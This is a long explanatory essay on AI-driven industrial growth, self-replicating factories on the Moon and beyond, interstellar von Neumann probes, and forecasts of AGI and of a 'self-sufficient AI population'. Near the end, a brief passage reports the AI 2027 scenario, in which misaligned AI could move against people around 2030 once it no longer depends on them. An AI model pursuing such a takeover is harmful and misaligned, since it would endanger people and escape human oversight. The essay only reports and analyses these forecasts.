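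Growth would take time to reach these rates because the United States, like the two-product economy with too many steel mills, has the wrong mix of industries. It produces plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation and another two to double again.

### Tasks, laws and choices

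Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. By then, he expects, AI would have learned the remaining tasks. But a 20-fold increase is only a little more than four doublings. For production to grow a millionfold with the same workforce, people could do no more than a millionth of the work. If AI never learned a few of the tasks, production could still grow a lot, but not indefinitely.

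The economists Jones and Tonetti expect such tasks, which they call weak links, to hold growth back for decades. In the main version of their model, automation makes output only 4 per cent higher in 2040, and 19 per cent higher in 2060, than it would otherwise have been. This forecast differs from yearly doubling mostly because the starting points differ. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from the past, when about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks became automated each year. Binder starts from AI that can do all of them, and he needs it to do only industrial tasks, because an economy can build factories without automating babysitting or legal work.

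Governments could also forbid or slow the construction. Binder thinks they will slow it but doubts that they could stop it, because a country that allowed robots would soon be far richer and stronger than one that did not. The notes to an interview with him by the research group Forethought describe yearly doubling as holding even under heavy regulation. His argument is persuasive about governments' motives, but it assumes that they could not agree on limits and enforce them. That would be easier if an essential input, such as advanced chips, came from only a few places. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine counterarguments and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted, partly because it leaves open questions about regulation and physical bottlenecks.

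Even if nobody forbids the growth, owners have to want it. One reader asked Binder who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that factories can make factories without consumers, and that an arms race has no natural limit. The speed depends more directly on how much owners reinvest. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown such an industrial explosion to be possible but objects that his analysis gives very little indication of how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because a von Neumann rate is a maximum that applies only if machines can do all the work and people let them. Binder himself writes that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen, and that such predictions may be right. His results make slow growth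 hard to defend if full automation arrives, but they do not help to estimate how likely full automation is.

### Better designs and the energy limit

These estimates assume that AI only runs machines people have already designed. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumed that AI could also choose production methods suited to an economy where labour is nearly free. He considered only methods that people use now or have used in the past, and estimated a doubling time of four to eight months.

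Some of the gain comes from removing what only human workers need, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, and Binder is most confident about this part. More comes from going back to older methods. A steel mill of 1947 employed more workers than a modern one but used less machinery per tonne of steel, which is an advantage when robots supply the labour. He calculates that the von Neumann rate of American industry has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced workers with equipment.

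The rest comes from building things to wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so for nearly all of that time the machine contributes a negligible share of total output. A cheaper machine that lasts a few years would be a better use of steel. Binder is less sure how far engineers could take this, because each kind of equipment has its own physical limits.

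Energy limits how fast any new design could copy itself. A power source's energy payback time is how long it must run to yield the energy used to build it. If solar panels had a payback time of 200 days and all their output went into making more panels, the stock could grow by at most 0.5% a day. At that rate, it would double in about 139 days. Large solar farms now have a payback time of about a year.

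Binder designed a much lighter system that has to last only one year. Its solar panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots unroll on the ground and pin down with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals, generate the electricity. Batteries store some of it by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again, and aluminium lines carry power 1,000 kilometres.

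Building this system takes about 0.9 megajoules per watt of steady supply. A watt is one joule per second, so the system takes 900,000 seconds, or about ten days, to supply as much energy as was used to build it. Nearly two-thirds of the construction energy goes into cables, converters and the transmission line, and only about a sixth into the panel.

With a ten-day energy payback, the energy system could double every week if only panels, batteries and lines had to grow. Counting the energy needed to build the smelters and factories that make them raises the shortest doubling time to 13 days, and allowing for the time to build factories and process materials raises it to 16. Even if materials spent twelve days in transit between one step and the next, the system could double within about a month.

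These figures cover only the energy supply. Binder calculates that even if energy were free, an economy with current machinery could double no faster than about every five and a half months (a growth rate of about 1.5 a year). Machine tools and steel would then limit growth, so doubling the whole economy in weeks would also require radical changes to machinery. He concedes that robots, vehicles and chips are harder to assess from basic physics and might impose tighter limits.

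The design is also unproven. Manufacturers do not yet produce the type of perovskite panel it uses at large scale, and one of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also relied on an AI model, Claude, to size the 36 kinds of plant and estimate how long each would take to build. The result is good evidence that energy does not rule out doubling in weeks, but it is not evidence that industry could reach that speed soon.

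### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master mental work before physical work, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. They therefore arrange control and design in a sequence of three overlapping stages.

With AI-directed human labour, people do the physical work while AI plans it and advises each worker through cameras and microphones. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise output about tenfold, and a summary of their argument written for Forethought says it could happen within a few years. They multiply a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run organisations and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs, then round down from twelve. The gains probably overlap, because the best-run firms tend to attract the best workers. A tenfold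 rise would also need far more energy and materials unless AI greatly reduced waste. Binder's figure of four years for one doubling of electricity generation makes tenfold growth in a few years look optimistic.

**Autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace the human workers and can make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways.

- American manufacturing produces goods worth about half the value of its equipment and buildings each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI could shorten it to a year or less.
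- A $100,000 humanoid robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But robots would also have to build new factories, and building them quickly costs more, which lengthens the doubling time to one or two years. Savings on human thinking might bring it back to about one.

Davidson and Hadshar's overall estimate is about a year, although in one passage they allow a few years. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. The agreement between their estimate and Binder's is less reassuring because the two are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of output with equipment, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series.

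With **nanotechnology**, atomic-scale machines build larger structures. Davidson and Hadshar expect small machines to copy themselves faster, as small organisms do. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit on doubling time. Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*

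Fruit flies and rats are as weak a guide to industry as cells are. Binder's energy calculation is a firmer reason for caution. Nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it long distances would have much the same energy requirements as his thin solar power system, and would still take weeks to double. Only machines that did everything locally might double in days.

An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* made a less exotic version of the argument. Many industrial processes run about five times faster when the equipment is five times smaller, so the engineer estimated that a miniature machine shop could double in five weeks. But furnaces and electric motors, which are among the things a self-replicating industry needs most, do not shrink as well.

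### Twenty doublings

After 20 doublings, an industry would be about a million times its original size (2^20 = 1,048,576). A 100-tonne seed factory, the smallest set of equipment that can grow into a self-replicating industry, would become about 100 million tonnes of machinery.

| Doubling time | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 40 years |
| 1 year | 20 years |
| 6 months | 10 years |
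| 1 month | 20 months |
| 16 days | 10½ months |

An initial delay adds only its own length to these totals, but a change in the doubling time affects all 20 doublings. If a government takes five years to permit the first factory, growth at one doubling a year takes 25 years instead of 20. If supply problems stretch each doubling from one year to two, it takes 40 years.

Doubling times might also shorten. Davidson and Hadshar estimate, based on how costs have fallen in other industries, that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year, a millionfold increase would then take two to nine years. They warn that if one kind of equipment improved more slowly, it could hold back the rest.

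The difference between two years and 40 is enormous for forecasts about people, but it hardly matters for the argument from self-replicating probes. Even at ten years per doubling, a millionfold increase would take 200 years, which is negligible beside the million years or more that a probe would need to cross the galaxy. Slow factories therefore cannot explain why we see no sign of aliens, though a civilisation's failure to achieve full automation, or its decision not to use it, might.

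Earth's energy supply would limit the whole economy to fewer than 20 doublings. People use about 18 terawatts. Covering all land with Binder's panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, enough for about eight doublings. Even all the sunlight that reaches the planet, roughly 200,000 terawatts, would allow only 13. A small seed factory could grow a millionfold on Earth, but the world economy could do so only if most of its industry were off the planet.

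## From factories on Earth to industry in space and interstellar probes

Getting from factories on Earth to a von Neumann probe takes seven steps: landing a seed factory off Earth, getting it to make all its own parts, letting it grow, building a launcher, crossing to another star, slowing down, and building again. Engineers have drawn up designs for the first three. The next three rest mostly on calculations from known physics, and the last rests on little more than a comparison with living things.

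### A hundred tonnes on the Moon

Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, proposed the first step, self-copying machinery on the Moon, in a speech in September 1979. He thought that 100 tonnes of it could grow in 20 years into an industry able to make 9 million tonnes of aluminium a year, and that engineers could develop the machinery in "a decade or so". Freitas and Merkle describe a calculation that a NASA working group made the same year. A 100-tonne factory would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells if it made nothing else, but less than 20 years if it made more factories first.

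The following summer NASA ran a ten-week study of automation, and at Frosch's insistence four of the participants studied full self-replication. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes their design for a factory that starts as a disc 120 metres across and grows outwards. Robots melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make basalt slabs for the floor. Others dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and haul it to chemical plants, which use hydrofluoric acid to separate the elements. Other machines cast metal and basalt into parts, trim them with lasers and assemble them under a roof of solar cells three or four metres up.

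*Feasibility*, the engineering part of the study, estimates the mass of each component, including 22 tonnes for the solar roof, 12 for the paving robots, 4.4 for the mining robots, and 15 to 76 for the chemical plants. The total is between 63 and 146 tonnes. The team settled on 100 because it is a round number near the middle of that range and because about four Apollo missions could have landed that much. Shrinking the factory much further would have been hard, because the smallest practical acid plant weighs about a tonne and the design already needs two slightly larger ones.

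The team assumed that the factory would copy itself in one working year and then estimated what machinery that would take. They calculated that output could reach about a million tonnes a year after ten working years. In their table, that takes 20 calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. The figure assumes that every new machine is used to build more as soon as it is ready, which multiplies the industry 2.7 times per working year. If each factory only built its own copy, output after 20 calendar years would be 51,200 tonnes, about a twenty-fourth as much.

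The team designed for full autonomy because it was the harder case, but accepted that people on Earth might operate the machines remotely or supervise a computer that did the routine work. They estimated that a complete description of the seed would take up 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a phone today. In 1980 no software could run a factory from such a description, and AI would have to do this. NASA's next leadership declined to fund the plan.

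### Starting smaller and making chips last

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center dropped the requirement that the first factory be able to copy itself, because a factory that could would be expensive to launch. In their plan, the first shipment of machines builds a cruder set out of lunar soil, those machines build a better set, and so on until the industry can make everything it needs. They compare this to robots starting with the machinery of the 1700s and working up to the present, with engineers on Earth supplying the knowledge.

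The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes. It has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. It digs 20 kilograms of soil an hour and turns it into 4 kilograms of parts. Because early lunar alloys would be poor, the next set has to weigh 2.5 times as much, or about 19 tonnes. Sunlight near the lunar poles is sufficient for work about 70 per cent of the time, so its parts take about nine and a half months to make.

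| Generation | Who controls the robots | New products | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operators on Earth | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | All imported, inside finished machines |
| 2 | Operators on Earth | Plastics, rubber, some chemicals | Mostly imported; a few crude components made locally |
| 3 | Operators, with trials of autonomy | More chemicals, simple fabrics | 90% local; chips imported |
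| 4 | Robots under close supervision | Machines that print circuits on chips | 95% local |
| 5 | Robots under loose supervision | Chips, robots for export | 99% local |
| 6 | Robots, almost unaided | Everything | 100% local |

Each generation lasts two years in the main version of the model. If the printers run at full speed, 41 tonnes landed from Earth become about 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. At half speed, only 12 tonnes need to be landed, but they become 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots, and the industry takes about eight more years to reach the larger size.

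Chips come last because they are the hardest parts to make locally, but Metzger and colleagues found that within a few decades even these tiny parts would cost too much to keep launching from Earth.

But the percentages in the last column are targets that Metzger and colleagues put into the model. The model adds up masses, energy and working hours, and cannot show that a lunar laboratory could make a chip. They set aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment for building dust-free laboratories, and expected robots eventually to build chip-making machines there as easily as people do on Earth. That is the most doubtful assumption in the plan, given the tens of thousands of specialised inputs that Marinko counts in a modern chip plant. The first lunar chips could be much cruder than Earth's, which would make them easier to produce.

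The model is also sensitive to printing speed. Metzger and colleagues assumed 0.5 kilograms an hour, but commercial printers then managed only 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed, a generation could last ten years instead of two, and six generations could take 60 years. Metzger and colleagues proposed printing moulds and casting most parts in aluminium or iron, which should reach 1 kilogram an hour. Foundries on Earth already work this way, so I consider printing speed a smaller worry than the chips.

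### What better AI would change

At first, people on Earth would operate the lunar robots. Signals take about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so an operator would work in a simulation of the site while the robot copied the operator's movements. This should work for tightening screws on the Moon, but it would be useless in the asteroid belt, where the delay is far longer. Remote control also needs more operators as the number of robots grows, and Metzger and colleagues left the operators' wages out of the estimate. AI that could control the robots would remove the delay and most of the wage bill.

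Robots that assembled machines three times as quickly as in the main version would also cut the landed mass from 41 tonnes to about 12. If they took three times as long, the mass would rise to about 83 tonnes, because Earth would have to send more robots early on. Planners could avoid the extra cargo by letting the build-up take six to eight years longer.

Metzger and colleagues took their AI timeline from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to learn by trial and error by 2030 and to reason like people by 2050. The lunar plan needs only trial-and-error learning. Better AI could therefore make the build-up cheaper and let the industry spread beyond the Moon sooner, but faster printers and purer alloys would still require new equipment tested in lunar conditions.

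Launch costs are no longer a large obstacle. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 480*, estimated that landing 12 to 41 tonnes with SpaceX's Starship rocket would cost $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion at list prices, excluding the cost of developing the machines. According to *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), developing them and running a small crewed outpost beside them would take less than 30 per cent of the combined civil space budgets of the International Space Station's partner countries, and the outpost alone accounts for 22 per cent.

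In Metzger and colleagues' scenario, the lunar industry triples every year once it can supply itself. It therefore doubles every seven and a half months, compared with Binder's estimate of about a year for existing machinery on Earth. The industry would pass the energy use of the United States after 11 years. Long before then it would have to move, because the Moon's polar ice is limited. Metzger and colleagues planned to send 72 tonnes of equipment to the asteroid belt on six ships, using 1,400 tonnes of propellant made on the Moon.

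### A rocket that builds rockets

Freitas had designed an interstellar version before he joined the NASA team. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) starts from Daedalus, a fusion-powered craft that members of the British Interplanetary Society had designed to fly past Barnard's Star, about six light years away. Freitas's probe had to stop there and reproduce.

1. It fires its engines for four years, reaches 12 per cent of the speed of light and coasts for 43 years.
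2. It turns round and fires its remaining stages for about four years to slow down.
3. It goes into orbit around a small moon of a giant planet and lands a seed of 443 tonnes.
4. Over 500 years, the seed grows into a factory of 346,000 tonnes.
5. Over another 500 years, the factory builds and fuels one new probe.

The probe is so large mainly because it has to stop at its destination. A 107,000-tonne craft can slow a 1,000-tonne payload, but accelerating that craft takes a first stage a hundred times as heavy. The whole probe weighs 10.7 million tonnes, of which about 10 million is fuel. At least half of the fuel is helium-3, a rare gas that about 21 balloon-borne plants would have to filter from the giant planet's atmosphere for the full 500 years.

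Freitas's probe reproduces slowly, taking a thousand years per generation, because he made cautious assumptions about growth. His seed grows about 780-fold in its first 500 years, doubling every 52 years. If it doubled every year, it would reach the same size in about ten years. A factory that kept growing would also need far less than 500 years to build the probe.

Freitas wrote that his figures were meant to show that such a probe was plausible, not to serve as blueprints. Nobody had specified the materials for about 55 per cent of the probe's mass, excluding fuel, so he assumed a mix of elements based on what American industry used each year. He did not show that the seed could make every part of itself.

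### Taking Mercury apart

A rocket that carries all its own fuel uses most of it to move fuel. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) avoids this problem by launching probes with magnetic guns or lasers that stay in the Solar System. A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, built with material from Mercury, powers the launcher. The paper explores what known physics allows, assuming that people will eventually copy anything nature does and automate any task they can perform.

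Dismantling Mercury starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. A tenth of the power launches rock into space, at about 9 million joules per kilogram, and the rest goes into processing or is lost. Half of the rock becomes new solar collectors, which are in place after five years and beam power back to Mercury to launch more rock.

A rough calculation shows how fast the solar collectors could multiply. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the system captures a third of this, so the first square kilometre of collectors supplies 3 billion watts. A tenth of that power lifts about 33 kilograms of rock a second off the planet, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of that rock is enough for about 670 square kilometres of collectors, at 3.9 kilograms per square metre. Six such five-year rounds, each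 multiplying the area 670-fold, would be enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's own model takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet's mass leaves in the last four years.

Growing 670-fold in five years means doubling about every six and a half months. That is close to Binder's limit of five and a half months for current machinery with free energy, so the rate is not absurd. But the calculation tracks only energy. The excavators, refineries and launchers on Mercury would have to multiply as fast as the collectors, and the calculation accounts for them only through the assumed five-year processing time. Armstrong and Sandberg also note that nobody knows how to cool the planet's core while robots dig it up. Still, if each round took 50 years instead of five, the job would take about three centuries.

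### Crossing and slowing down

The energy to launch a small probe is easy to work out. A probe of 10 kilograms at 1 per cent of the speed of light moves at 3 million metres a second, so its kinetic energy is

½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

or 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much as 11,000 tonnes of TNT release. The same example appears in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, where Sergey Ivliev equates it with a few hours' output from one square kilometre of solar collector at Earth's distance from the Sun. That is somewhat optimistic. Such a collector receives 1.4 gigawatts of sunlight, so even without any losses it would need nine hours. With Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies, a third for the collector and a half for the launcher, it would need a little over two days.

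Armstrong and Sandberg chose much higher speeds because they wanted to reach other galaxies. Their replicator, the part that has to arrive and copy itself, weighs 30 grams, and a rocket slows it down at the end of the trip. The table shows how long the full solar swarm would have to run to send probes to every galaxy within reach.

| Engine for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass, 30-gram replicator | Time, 30-gram replicator | Time, 500-tonne replicator |
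|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 24 minutes | 754 years |

Probes without an engine would go only to galaxies so distant that the expansion of the universe would slow the probes before they arrived. The six hours in the paper's title are for probes with fusion engines.

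Slowing down is much less certain than launching. The fission probe starts braking at about a million times the mass of its replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that its engine extracts 90 per cent of the available energy from the uranium, and they admit that this may be their least conservative assumption. The engine also has to keep working while the probe burns most of its mass, until only 30 grams are left. A chain reaction in uranium needs hundreds of grams of fuel even in the best conditions, so the last part of braking would need some other method. Armstrong and Sandberg mention magnetic sails, which would push against the galaxy's magnetic field, but leave them out of the calculation.

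Most of this difficulty comes from the speed. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, a fission rocket with the same exhaust speed would add only 29 per cent to the mass of its payload. A 500-tonne replicator would then weigh about 640 tonnes at launch, and sending it with a launcher that was 50 per cent efficient would take less than four days of humanity's present energy use. The trip to the nearest star would take more than 400 years instead of about eight, but the difference is tiny compared with the age of the galaxy.

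Dust is a problem for fast probes too. Armstrong and Sandberg would give each probe a cross-section of one square centimetre and send 40 to each galaxy at the highest speed. They expect most of these to hit something on the longest journeys. Dust is much thicker inside the Milky Way, and they concede that launching directly from the Sun at these speeds might not be feasible.

### The step with the least engineering behind it

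The last step, building again at another star, is the least supported by engineering work. Armstrong and Sandberg had no design for a 30-gram replicator. They chose that mass from a range between a theoretical molecular machine, far lighter than a bacterium, and Freitas's seed, which they round up to 500 tonnes. Their main argument is that an acorn can weigh a gram and still build a tree that makes more acorns, and they add that roots extract minerals from all sorts of ground.

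The acorn is as weak a guide to industry as cells are, and it also grows in soil, air and water that earlier life has prepared. The first set of machines in Metzger and colleagues' plan weighs about 250,000 times as much as the 30-gram replicator and can't copy itself. That plan also allows imports until the sixth generation, whereas a probe at another star can't import chips, so it needs full closure from the day it lands.

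The computer may be heavy as well. Armstrong and Sandberg allow a few grams for storing the AI and the blueprints, but running an AI takes more hardware than storing it. The Initiative for Interstellar Studies (i4is) estimates that a payload with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes in the 2050s. That figure is very uncertain because estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely.

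None of this would matter much if a replicator of a few hundred tonnes could work, because any civilisation with a large industry in space could launch one. Nobody yet knows whether a system of that mass can make all of its own parts from local rock. The lunar industry would be the best test. If its sixth generation made its own chips from lunar soil without help, the remaining problem would be to fit that ability into a machine light enough for a rocket to bring to a stop at its destination.

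### Plans and hardware in 2026

Several companies announced plans in 2026 that relate to the early steps. The table lists SpaceX's plans, as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* reports them.

| Stage | Date | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Announced March 2026 | Terafab, a chip plant in Austin with Tesla and xAI, to make 1 terawatt of AI computing capacity a year, about 80% of it for orbit |
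| Satellites | Unveiled June 2026 | AI1, a data-centre satellite with about 120 kilowatts of computing |
| Launches | Target: end of 2027 | About 1 gigawatt of computing a year |
| Larger scale | "Within several years" | About 1 terawatt a year |
| Lunar industry | No date | Solar cells and radiators made on the Moon, and an electromagnetic launcher for satellites |

Google has a similar orbital computing project called Suncatcher, and Amazon and Blue Origin have also disclosed plans. Ivliev treats all these targets as commercial ambitions that nobody has yet validated.

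Adding a gigawatt a year would take about 8,300 satellites a year at 120 kilowatts each. SpaceX planned to ask the American communications regulator for permission to fly up to a million of them, which would total 120 gigawatts. Adding a terawatt a year would take more than eight million such satellites annually, so SpaceX would need much larger satellites or a much larger constellation.

Orbital data centres would create demand for launches and for power in space, but they would not bring closure any nearer, because factories on Earth would make every part. The lunar plan would bring it nearer by making parts on the Moon. Solar cells are among the first products in Metzger and colleagues' scheme, and radiators are mostly plain metal. An electromagnetic launcher on the Moon would also be a smaller version of Armstrong and Sandberg's. Its payloads would need to reach only 2.4 kilometres a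 second to escape the Moon's gravity, while a probe at 1 per cent of light speed needs 3,000, which takes about 1.6 million times as much energy per kilogram.

The evidence that SpaceX aims to build a von Neumann probe is a few remarks by its chief executive, Elon Musk. In February 2026 he said that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would be the first von Neumann machine. In June the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase asked him whether SpaceX should build a self-replicating spacecraft. Musk replied that "a legion of Optimi" with solar panels would be the first von Neumann probe, as reported in The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026). He gave no date for building or launching one. Robots could do the assembly and solar panels could supply the energy, but he didn't mention the mines, refineries and chip plants,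 or any way to reach another star.

Hardware for making things from lunar soil is much more modest. By the time Metzger and colleagues wrote, NASA and its partners had tested robotic excavators and taken small plants for extracting oxygen from soil to Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii. Nobody has yet made a machine part on the Moon from lunar material.

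## Forecasts of when AI could make self-replicating machines possible

Forecasters have published many dates for AGI, but hardly any for a machine that copies itself. A date for the first von Neumann probe therefore has to come from adding up stages:

launch date = date of AGI + time until robots can do industrial work + time until industry needs no people + time until such an industry works in space + time until it launches an interstellar probe

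The stages overlap, because some companies are developing robots and satellites while others work on AGI. Each delay is therefore only the extra time a stage takes after the previous one.

### AGI

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The group uses three thresholds.

- An Automated Coder is AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
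- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so good that the company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks that people do by thinking, and could automate all white-collar work.

TED-AI goes beyond AGI, which only has to match people at a competitive cost. None of the three thresholds requires a robot.

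*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. It put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. The main evidence was an estimate by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4 per cent.

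They then projected the trend forward in several ways. Their own model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold figure, gives even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027 (the median forecast). Extrapolating the speedup that staff say they get from AI gives mid-2028. Several of these methods use only data about Anthropic, so they are not fully independent. The group also could not determine why its earlier model had been wrong.

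The AI Futures Project's dates have moved by years in both directions. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026, the group expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Superintelligence and TED-AI are not quite the same threshold, but a shift of about six years within one year means that the current dates could easily move again.

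Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. These results are a good reason not to dismiss early dates for AGI, but Todd did not score forecasts about mines and factories.

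Other forecasters expect AGI somewhat later. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz gives a little under a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and says he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains why he expects superintelligence by 2030.

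Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), he put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50. They disagree about the "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computers and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this loop to continue for many rounds. If the loop stalls, progress depends on building more chips and power stations, so the date of AGI depends partly on the later stages.

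### Robots that can do industrial work

Erdil expects that in 2027 AI-controlled robots will do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Maintaining a blast furnace would require far more capable robots.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate what is holding robots back. Cotra notes that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and suspects that their main weakness is the AI controlling them. If so, better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. A human body can also work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not pay for itself.

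Lee's main evidence is a fleet of sidewalk delivery robots he saw at an American university six years earlier. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Their maker has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee knows of no breakthrough that the company was waiting for, and he suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins held it back. One company's experience is modest evidence, since a robot able to do most factory jobs would earn far more than a delivery robot.

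Lee estimates that getting from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Even if factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would take a little over 13 years to make 100 million and about 17 to make a billion, both within Lee's range. A shorter schedule would require faster doubling, more robots in the first year, or a lower target. Lee allows that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them.

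### An industry that needs no people

The published milestone closest to a self-replicating machine is the "self-sufficient AI population". *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines this as AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, that could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died suddenly. The AIs would have to repair the power supply, mine quartz, refine it into silicon, etch chips, and build places to house them. This amounts to full closure for an entire industrial economy, with machines doing all the work.

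The definition covers use as well as ability. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them, the population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra expects companies to close the gap between ability and use within a couple of years, because automated supply chains would be faster and cheaper. In January 2026 she wrote that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

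Lee's median forecast is 50 years, with a less than 10 per cent chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never does. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If he uses the term in its usual sense, which covers physical as well as mental work, his median is only about four years later than Cotra's, even though he is much more doubtful than Kokotajlo about a sudden leap in AI.

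Lee's strongest argument is that manufacturing depends on knowledge nobody has written down. Thousands of engineers, for example, know which settings stop a particular machine from failing. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge before then, because automating those jobs is profitable, and that a very capable AI could rediscover it by experiment. Her first reply is convincing for chip plants but less so for thousands of obscure suppliers upstream, where a company would earn little by automating any one job. For those jobs, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that can learn unfamiliar work.

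Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of most jobs and people to do the rest. Even at 99 per cent, industry could grow only about a hundredfold before it needed more workers, so it would fall short of self-replication.

Nobody has measured how far today's industry is from the milestone. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are now needed to sustain the existing AI population. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain, count the people at each step, and track the number over time. Her date and Lee's now rest mainly on judgement, and this count would show whether progress was matching either one.

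In the fastest published scenario, AI has automated enough of the economy by around 2030 to survive without people. Misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, could therefore move against people that early, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that any single event will bring such a change. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

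### Industry in space and an interstellar launch

Very few people have put dates on the last two stages, and those who have disagree widely. Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology "a year or two" after it comes into existence. She did not say that the spacecraft would copy themselves, and launching one would be a further step.

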